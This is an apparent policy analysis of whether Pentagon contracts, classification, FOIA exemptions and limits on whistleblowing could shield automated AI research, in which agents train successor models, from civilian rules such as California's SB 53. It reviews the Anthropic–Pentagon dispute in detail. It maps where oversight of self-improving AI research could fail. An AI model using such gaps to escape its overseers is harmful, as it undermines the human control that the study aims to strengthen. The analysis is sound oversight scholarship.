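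The final training run is only part of the cost of a new model, because the developer also has to pay its researchers and run many experiments before it knows what to train. At these prices, though, an official could buy a single frontier training run without exceeding the ceiling.

The Pentagon has shown little sign of wanting to use these contracts for frontier research. Its January 2026 strategy called for purchasing criteria that would give it new models within 30 days of their public release, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the leading company might change every month, so the department needed several suppliers (Vincent).

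These figures are good evidence that the Pentagon isn't financing frontier research through the 2025 agreements, but much weaker evidence that a contract couldn't protect such research from a civilian limit. SB 53's exception for federal contracts has no minimum value, and a future exemption might not have one either. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's agreement is for a fixed amount and is exempt from federal cost accounting standards. Under a similar deal, a developer could accept $2 million, spend $200 million of its own money on the project, and still describe the whole project as contract work.

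### Classified computers and cleared staff

On a classified network, the developer would have trouble finding enough computing power and people. AI companies have also depended on other firms to get onto these networks, as Anthropic did on Palantir and Amazon. An April article in Fortune (2026) compares these firms to the radios and runways that a new warplane needs.

The Pentagon has not published the number of AI chips on its classified networks. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the January strategy orders a "substantial expansion" of AI computing, from data centers to equipment in the field. Field equipment can run a small model but cannot train a frontier one. The May 2026 agreements with technology companies will add some capacity, but SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products they cover. Nvidia, one of the suppliers,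 sells chips as well as software for developing neural networks.

The Energy Department has at least one classified machine that is large enough. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 processors that can train AI models as well as simulate nuclear weapons. If each worked at the speed assumed above, the machine could perform 10^26 operations in about 65 days. A commercial developer is unlikely to train its next model there, because weapons scientists would have to give up the machine for more than two months. But El Capitan shows that computing on this scale can be kept secret when the government pays for both the machine and the secrecy.

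Automated AI research also needs computing power for the agents and their experiments. A classified project with a few hundred agents could do useful work, but it would be a poor substitute for a research program like Anthropic's, which has about 30,000.

Researchers who can do classified work are also scarce, because with rare exceptions only US citizens can get a security clearance, and frontier developers recruit from many countries. Supporting a finished model takes far fewer people than building its successor. OpenAI has said that cleared engineers and safety researchers will support its classified deployment, but it has not said how many.

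The newest model might also reach the classified network too late to give its developer much of a head start. In the invented case, the waiting period runs from March 1 to May 30. If the developer released the model publicly on April 1 and the Pentagon received it 30 days later, on May 1, only 29 days of the wait would remain. To get most of the head start, the developer would have to install an unreleased model on the network, and the government would have to approve it unusually fast.

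Unclassified work in the developer's own data centers avoids all of these problems. The whole research staff could take part and use the newest model as soon as it was ready. The project would need no secrets, because agents that plan machine-learning experiments can learn and practice on public problems. Unclassified work also wouldn't look odd for a military customer. The great majority of military work is unclassified, as Fortune (2026) noted in its September coverage of the Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

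However, a developer trying to avoid scrutiny would lose the protection of official secrecy and would have to rely on a confidentiality term or the exemption itself.

### What a developer could bring back

How much of the research returns to civilian use depends partly on who owns the results. Biddle's account does not cover the patent and data terms of the four Pentagon agreements, but general Pentagon guidance and the Energy Department's model contracts show what the government usually asks for.

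In August 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department wants enough rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life, with or without the company that built it. The department learned the need for such rights from earlier weapons purchases. Government auditors found in 2006 that the Army and Air Force had bought systems, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport plane, without all the technical data they needed to change how they maintained them.

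The Pentagon wants these terms so it can change a system and hire someone else to work on it. It doesn't need to stop the original developer from using the same methods elsewhere.

The Energy Department's agreements for the Genesis Mission are more explicit. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* offers two sets of patent terms, one based on a standard federal clause that lets a contractor keep its inventions while the government gets a free license to use them. The samples also offer a choice between "open" and "proprietary" data rights.

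Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* contains an open clause that lets the recipient claim copyright in data it first produces under the agreement. The recipient must, however, give the government and other project participants the permissions they need to use, copy and make new works from that data. In federal contracts, "data" generally includes software. A frontier developer would dislike sharing code with other participants, some of whom might be competitors, and would presumably ask for the proprietary version of the clause.

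For unclassified projects, ordinary intellectual-property terms would do almost nothing to prevent return flow from defense work back to companies, and some would encourage it. The Pentagon's own agreements provide for a little of it by letting companies receive datasets that measure how well a model performs defense tasks. If the scores are reliable, a developer can use these datasets as a target for reinforcement learning.

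Classification would be more restrictive. A model trained on secret intelligence could not leave the network, because its weights might reveal that intelligence. Logs and code would have to pass the security review before they could leave. If the government classified a training method itself, the developer could not use it on ordinary company computers or explain it to employees who lack clearances.

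Officials may not always be able to classify a method, because Executive Order 13526, which set the main classification rules in 2009, bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. A general improvement in training efficiency could count as such research. Officials could argue that it would help a rival state build better military AI, which is true of nearly any advance in the field.

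Suppose the agents in the invented case try 500 changes to a training method on a classified network in April, and three of them work. The government might classify the details of all three, but the engineers would still know that the other 497 had failed. Back at the company, they might never suggest those changes, which could save the commercial program months of experiments without anyone disclosing a secret. Such knowledge is the hardest part of return flow to control, and a developer could keep it from spreading only by separating the classified and commercial researchers for a long time.

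### Rules that come with a contract

The published rules in defense contracts mostly govern how the military uses a finished system, and none of them covers automated AI research.

The best-known rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's February agreement cites it and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The directive covers weapons, and the testing requirement applies before deployment. A developer could therefore build autonomous research agents, which can work for hours without instructions, and use them to train a successor without reaching the stage at which the directive applies.

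Other testing requirements are looser than one might expect for such awards. After the 2025 round, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had checked the four companies' models for safety before signing. An official replied by describing the awards' goals, and the office was not fully open about whether or how it had checked the models. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf pointed out that such testing usually takes much longer than the time available before these awards, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. The January strategy also calls for faster evaluation and certification.

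OpenAI negotiated some protections for itself, including the right to end the agreement if the government breaks the terms. Its February amendment has a section titled "System Oversight," which the government redacted in full. The section might require someone to monitor what agents do on the classified network, which would be relevant to automated research, but the title is too general to tell. The documents released so far on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section.

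Trope explains that a standard clause in procurement contracts requires a contractor to keep working while it contests a decision by the government's contracting officer. A developer that stopped its contract research because it came to believe the work was dangerous could therefore be in breach. Prototype agreements are exempt from the regulation that requires the clause, so the parties to those agreements can negotiate their own terms.

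Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls this way of governing AI "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but deeply inadequate. Her paper *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) is mainly about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The two parties to a contract set its rules, so they could include a waiting period for automated research, but neither has an obvious reason to ask for one. Senator Gillibrand's S. 4656 would add only a duty to report.

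The Pentagon's preferred contract terms could strengthen a civilian limit on AI research. In its January strategy, the department said it would seek the right to "any lawful use" of the AI it buys, with no restrictions from the companies' own policies. Those terms would appear to let officials use a commercial model for automated AI research as long as the law allowed it. If Congress passed a waiting period that also applied to the government's own projects, the contract would not permit officials to use a new model this way until the wait ended.

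## What outsiders can learn about research under contract

Even if a waiting period covered the government's own projects, enforcing it would depend on someone noticing when a developer broke it. A defense contract makes research harder for most outsiders to see, but it also creates government records and gives some officials a right to ask questions.

### Award records and freedom of information requests

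The Pentagon often announces large awards when it makes them, as it did with OpenAI's in June 2025. Smaller awards usually first become public through the federal procurement database, where the Pentagon's entries normally appear only after 90 days. In the invented case, the parties sign on March 2, so the entry would appear around May 31. A classified contract might never appear in the database.

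The entries contain little about the work. HigherGov's copy of the record for OpenAI's Cyber Command agreement includes little beyond the label "AI platform training" and a location, Columbia, Maryland. According to HigherGov, another change extended OpenAI's prototype agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. That entry shows that the agreement was still running, but not what OpenAI would do in the extra year.

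Anyone can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the act does not cover a company's own files. If a developer builds research agents with its own money and tells no agency, there is nothing to request. Under a contract, the Pentagon holds an agreement, amendments and progress reports. The public could in principle learn more about the research from these records, but three of the act's exemptions let the Pentagon withhold most of the useful parts.

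Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. Judges can review the classification, but they usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records if the answer would reveal a secret. The Pentagon might well reply this way to a request about the classified-network version of the invented case.

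FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Under one such statute, 10 U.S.C. 4021(i), nobody can use FOIA to compel the release of certain material for five years after the Pentagon receives it. The material includes a company's proposal and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information that it submits in confidence while seeking an agreement. The section is mainly about research agreements, but it also protects bidders for prototype agreements because the Pentagon makes those under the same authority.

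Proposals for ordinary procurement contracts have similar protection, but the provision for these agreements also covers separate business plans and technical papers. In the invented case, outsiders couldn't obtain the developer's plan for the research agents for nearly five years after the 90-day wait ended. The provision protects what a company submits to win an agreement, so it would not by itself keep the signed text secret, and it probably doesn't cover progress reports the company delivers later.

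Those reports would usually fall under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, many courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information now generally qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A training method would easily qualify. Agencies also notify companies before releasing such material and let them object, so the developer can influence what the public sees.

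Records requests can reveal very little about even a small contract. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a request to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had paid a generative AI company more than $100,000. The laboratory refused to explain the purpose of the research and sent many fully redacted pages.

Requests are also slow. The Department of War reported that its backlog had grown from 21,436 requests to 30,476. It gave the increase as 27%, but by its own figures the increase is about 42%. It also acknowledged shortages of staff and resources. A request filed on March 2 would be very unlikely to produce a copy of a contract by May 30.

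### The Intercept's lawsuit

The Intercept's case against the Pentagon shows how much a determined requester can get. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the outlet asked for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, limiting its request to final, signed documents.

By September 2026, about fourteen months after the July 2025 awards, the lawsuit had produced the 400 or so pages on the four developers' agreements, but only one of the contracts for classified networks, OpenAI's. The government redacted the tasks it had added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, which correspond roughly to Exemptions 1 and 4. Any task to train a successor model would probably be among those additions, so the redactions cover the most relevant part of the agreements.

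There was a dispute about whether the early February version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled "P00003," was a contract. This version contained the clause on "minimal refusal rates." A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept reported that none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

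The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether this was the final agreement, and the lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested the document might be a draft, but wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. Tiedeman promised a full explanation and later stopped answering. Some days after the first confirmation, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

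OpenAI's denial was broader. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final agreement left it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the phrase appeared in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. Neither party released the full signed agreement, and no public document has since settled the matter.

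OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Parties often keep the same number on a document while they negotiate its wording, so a signature on "P00003" does not prove which text they signed. But the explanation would mean that the Pentagon's records staff released a draft that the request had excluded, and that the Pentagon's lawyer then confirmed the wrong document. The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, but the disputed documents came from the Pentagon.

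Confusion about which text was signed may matter more to a regulator than what the clause says. Under SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts, whether a developer must report could depend on the exact signed wording. If the government's own lawyer can't reliably identify that wording, a state official who has only the developer's description of it is poorly placed to dispute a claimed conflict.

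Companies sometimes publish contract terms voluntarily. OpenAI released extracts from its February agreement that name the surveillance laws its models must follow and restrict domestic law-enforcement uses. Such extracts are useful, but a company chooses which passages to publish and when. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that it had supported American forces since June 2024, which was five months before it announced its work with Palantir for defense agencies.

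### Reports to California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish some documents and send others to the state in confidence. The developer can redact the published documents without anyone's approval, removing trade secrets and cybersecurity details as well as national security matters. The act names no official who may inspect the unredacted versions, which the developer keeps, so the attorney general would probably have to demand them in an investigation or lawsuit.

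A contract can trigger a public report that internal research would not. According to AGORA's text of the act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. In the company-machines version of the invented case, only the developer's engineers use the model, so the developer publishes nothing. If government staff also used it, as they might in the classified-network version, the developer would have to publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on them, and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, with redactions.

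The developer might avoid this through the act's exception for sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate that same model. The exception suits a project in which the Pentagon helps test or fine-tune the model, but it fits less well when the parties use the finished model to build research agents.

The quarterly summary of risks from internal use is more relevant to automated research, but the public never sees it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists changes the bill's author made to satisfy opponents. One change replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Another removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

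California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to employees with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share accident reports with legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymized annual figures on accidents, but the act requires no similar figures on internal use.

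If a Pentagon contract stopped a developer from describing a project in its summary, only a few people in a state office would lose the information, since the public would not have received it anyway. The people in that office might not know that anything was missing.

Accident reports are also confidential, and California could eventually stop receiving some of them. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require reports to California. If the Pentagon adopted such a rule for its suppliers and the office accepted it, the state might no longer hear about accidents in defense projects.

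SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its own safety framework. Suppose a company says it always follows its framework, which requires people to approve every experiment. If its agents are running experiments without approval under a Pentagon contract, that statement could violate the act unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. Saying nothing would be much safer for the company, so the rule protects the public from false assurances better than from secrecy.

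### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose information likely to matter to investors, but 17 CFR 240.0-6 bars listed companies from including classified information in their regular reports. A company must first submit the material to the responsible government agency, then file a statement from the agency that the omitted information is classified or that its status is still undecided. A nearly identical rule, 17 CFR 230.171, covers the documents companies file before selling new shares.

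The exception lets a company withhold the details of a secret project, but the project's financial effects may still appear in its reports. In July 2025, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin reported losses of $950 million on a classified program in its aeronautics business without identifying the program. Investors would learn much less about a profitable $2 million research agreement at a large AI developer, which could usually leave it out as too small to matter.

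Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a good test of this route. The company filed it on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks among the filing's roughly 300. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research," and that misbehavior by those models could affect the training of later ones. It also warned that it could become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend.

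Nolan highlights Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Anthropic warned that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported similar warnings on October 2. Investors can learn from these warnings that Anthropic has a bad relationship with an important customer, but not what research that customer might buy.

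The size of a research contract alone would rarely require a company like Anthropic to disclose it. Even the full Pentagon award would be tiny next to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $16.8 billion.

The research itself might matter more to investors. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, interprets the filing as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. If he is right, a law delaying such research would be a serious business risk, and a contract exempting a developer from the delay could be valuable enough to disclose. But a company's lawyers might decide that a general warning about changing regulations and government work is enough.

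### What employees may report

Employees know far more than investors do, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also can't make them sign a contract that forbids such reports.

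The committee's list of late changes also includes removing contractors from this protection. "Contractors" here means people who work for a developer without being its employees, such as outside testers. A developer's own safety staff remain covered when the company takes on a defense contract. SB 53 does not protect Palantir or Amazon employees who help run a model on a classified network unless their employer is itself a frontier developer, though other laws may.

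The provision also leaves out many of the developer's own engineers, because they build research agents rather than manage risk. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, but it does not cover every lawful activity they consider dangerous. SB 53's whistleblower rules also exclude risks from lawful federal activity, so a developer working for the government could also argue that the rules do not apply.

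Secrecy restricts even the employees SB 53 covers. A person signs a nondisclosure agreement before receiving classified information, and giving that information to someone without authorization can be a crime. SB 53 protects employees from their employer, but it does not give California's attorney general access to classified information. A cleared safety researcher who saw AI agents training a successor on a classified network could not safely describe the project to the attorney general's staff.

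If the work were done on company machines and involved no classified material, the same researcher could tell the attorney general everything. The developer might object that its Pentagon contract required silence and overrode SB 53, but the researcher would then face a dispute over state law rather than a possible prosecution for revealing secrets.

Cleared employees do have federal channels for reporting problems. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a Pentagon contractor may not retaliate against employees who report problems such as gross waste, violations of law related to a contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The protection covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, or a Pentagon official who oversees the contract. The law also covers employees of subcontractors, which makes it broader than SB 53 in this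 respect. A classified report must still go to someone with the right clearance, through a secure channel.

The law refers to contracts and grants, so a developer might argue that it does not cover prototype agreements. It also excludes disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies. People on those projects have to use separate procedures, chiefly the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. That act lets them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can forward it through the head of the agency to the congressional intelligence committees. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify.

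An exemption from a civilian limit would make these reporting channels less useful. The exempted project would be legal, so a researcher would have to report that it was dangerous rather than that it broke the law. A "specific" danger is hard to prove when the worry is about what a future model might do.

### Officials who see more under a contract

A contract gives some officials information they would otherwise have no right to demand. If a developer does restricted research on its own, the Pentagon may know only what newspapers report. Once the Pentagon is the customer, its staff can ask what it is paying for. The four developers' 2025 agreements already require the companies to brief Pentagon staff on models and risks.

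The contracting officer, who signs and administers an agreement for the government, sees the full text, including the parts left out of the public version. The officer also receives the finished work and approves payment. Under a fixed-amount agreement like OpenAI's, the officer may not need detailed accounts of how many people or chips the developer used. The officer's job is to make sure the Pentagon gets what it bought. Unless the contract says otherwise, that doesn't include checking whether the developer also used a training method in a commercial model.

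Auditors can sometimes see more. Federal law generally requires prototype agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments to let the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examine the company's records. The Pentagon can waive this requirement in some cases. If an agreement has a $200 million ceiling but only $2 million committed, there might be a dispute about which figure counts toward the threshold. The auditors' access is also tied to the agreement, so it would not necessarily extend to the developer's commercial research.

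The Pentagon's inspector general can demand contract records, subpoena a company's documents, interview cleared staff and read classified files. This makes the office one of the few bodies that could follow research from a secret project into a company's products. But the secretary of defense can stop an investigation to protect certain national security interests, and Congress must then be told. The office's independence is also less secure now because President Trump dismissed its head and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

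Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to learn about classified work, but their staff do. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the appropriations committees can ask how each spends its money. The Pentagon may brief only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defense committee on its most closely held programs. These legislators might hear that a project uses AI agents, but without expert staff present they could struggle to tell whether the agents are doing ordinary software work or training a successor model.

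Legislators who learn something alarming may not be able to tell the public what it is. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. The public learned what he meant in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The government could keep its interpretation of an AI exemption secret in the same way.

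Government model testers have technical expertise that most of these officials lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested developers' models under voluntary agreements, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Testers can find out whether a model is good at AI research, but usually not whether the developer is using it to train the next one, because that requires access to training logs and computing records rather than to the model. A contract could provide that access, but the people running the project would have to invite the testers in.

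The rules these officials work under partly determine how carefully they look. The Brennan Center thinks the Biden administration's rules for managing AI risk were inadequate from the start and that the Trump administration may weaken them further. Those rules cover the government's own use of AI, so even strict enforcement of them would not enforce a state's waiting period.

The developer may also not know how the government uses its tools. When asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know, according to Biddle. The company might not know what research agents had built if government employees ran them on a classified network. If company engineers ran them, officials might not know what the engineers later used in their work on a commercial model. Someone would have to compare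 the two projects to detect return flow, and neither SB 53 nor the published Pentagon terms give anyone that task.

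## Whether developers or the government would decide

Restricted research can move to a defense contract only if the Pentagon wants to buy it and a developer either agrees to do it or can be forced to by the government. The best evidence on who prevails when they disagree is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though it was about the use of finished models rather than research on new ones.

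### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier until the autumn of 2025. The department's security agency had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

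Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. Once the Pentagon had a model on its own systems, the company could not read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

The dispute began in talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself.

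From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The court later released the emails. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) concludes from them that the two sides were fighting over guardrails rather than access.

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo extended the demand to every contract for AI services, in a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

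Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

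Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

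OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same day, accepting "all lawful purposes" with some restrictions. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post written anonymously in consultation with a specialist in national security law, doubted that these restrictions added much. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and the post suggested that the general permission at the start of the agreement might outweigh the later clauses. OpenAI officials replied that "lawful" meant lawful on the day of signing, which the post considered an unusual way to read a contract.

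The same disagreement would affect a civilian limit on AI research. If "lawful" refers to the law in force at the time, a new waiting period that applied to the Pentagon would also restrict what its existing contracts allow, and a later exemption would lift that restriction without any amendment to the contracts. If OpenAI is right, the contract's meaning would not change, although the Pentagon would still have to obey the new law.

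### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers manipulation by "any person." Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on March 9 it filed one case there and another in a California district court.

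In Anthropic's California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

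In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the 2010 law. She rejected only a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against particular agencies.

The government's behavior hurt its case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin also found it hard to reconcile the designation with Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. By the summer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

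The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation.

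Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law refers to sabotage and malicious functions, she read it as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract restriction. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning to whichever company replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

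Lawyers outside the case disagree too. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, criticized Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On the other side, Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

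On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

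At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin's ruling had set aside the one under the 2010 law and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but could not stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

### What a developer can refuse

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and nobody forced it to supply Claude without them, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. It told the California court that the full set of measures could remove 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." A company of Anthropic's size could survive that loss, but a smaller developer, or one that relied more on government work, might have dropped the restrictions.

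Refusing to do research should be legally easier than restricting a product the military already uses. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning depended on the risk that Anthropic would manipulate Claude so that it stopped performing some function, and a developer that declines to build research agents isn't manipulating any product. But even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so the developer could still lose its contracts at renewal.

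The distinction between use and research is less clear if government staff want to do the research themselves. In the classified-network version of the invented case, they might run the developer's newest model as a research agent and have it train a successor. A developer could prevent this only by restricting how the Pentagon used the model, as Anthropic tried to do for surveillance and weapons. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions did not cover automated AI research. Under the terms Anthropic offered, the Pentagon could apparently have used Claude for this if it had the computers and the staff.

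The courts also disagreed about training. Lin found it reassuring that a Claude model does not change after installation, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new one before approving it. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about the next version, because Anthropic shapes each model's behavior through training and the department, the majority wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." By this reasoning, a developer's control over how it trains later models can be a security risk even if the current model works perfectly.

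A developer might therefore worry about slowing its own research. Suppose it voluntarily delayed a successor model for six months because it considered the automated research behind the model unsafe. The Pentagon could argue that the delay denied the military a capability it needed. That argument would go well beyond the D.C. Circuit's decision, which concerned changes to a product, not failure to make a new one. But Henderson's warning suggests that a cautious company lawyer might read the ruling that broadly.

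One company's refusal also does little to stop the research. OpenAI and xAI both signed while Anthropic held out. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can give a controversial project to the most willing one. Stopping the project would require all the leading developers to refuse, and each would know that a rival could gain months of restricted research by accepting.

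Pressure from employees might make developers more likely to refuse. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But OpenAI kept its agreement and Google signed one in April, so the pressure had little effect on the decision to sell to the military. It might have more effect on a research project, which depends on a small number of specialists who could resign.

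### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did, so no court has decided whether the act could compel a developer to supply a model without restrictions.

The government would find it harder to compel research. The act's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A developer that sells access to a finished model could argue that it doesn't sell research on successor models to anyone. The government would reply that the developer does this research every day for itself. The developer's argument seems to me to fit the ordinary meaning of the regulations better, but a court reviewing a wartime order might be reluctant to accept it.

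The government's power to compel research is also limited in practice, because officials can order a company to start a project but can't easily get good ideas from reluctant researchers.

The act could matter more when the developer is willing. It protects companies from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying with an order under the act, and the Pentagon routinely attaches the act's priority ratings to its ordinary purchases. If a state fined a developer for breaking a waiting period, the developer could claim this protection for work on a rated order. A court might answer that the order required the research agents but did not require the developer to build them before May 30. That answer would be much weaker if the order set a delivery date of April 30. A developer might then quietly welcome an order that appeared to compel it.

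The government has also used the act to learn about research before release. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require developers to report training any model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could restore the requirement without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the underlying powers in force.

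### Restraints on releasing models

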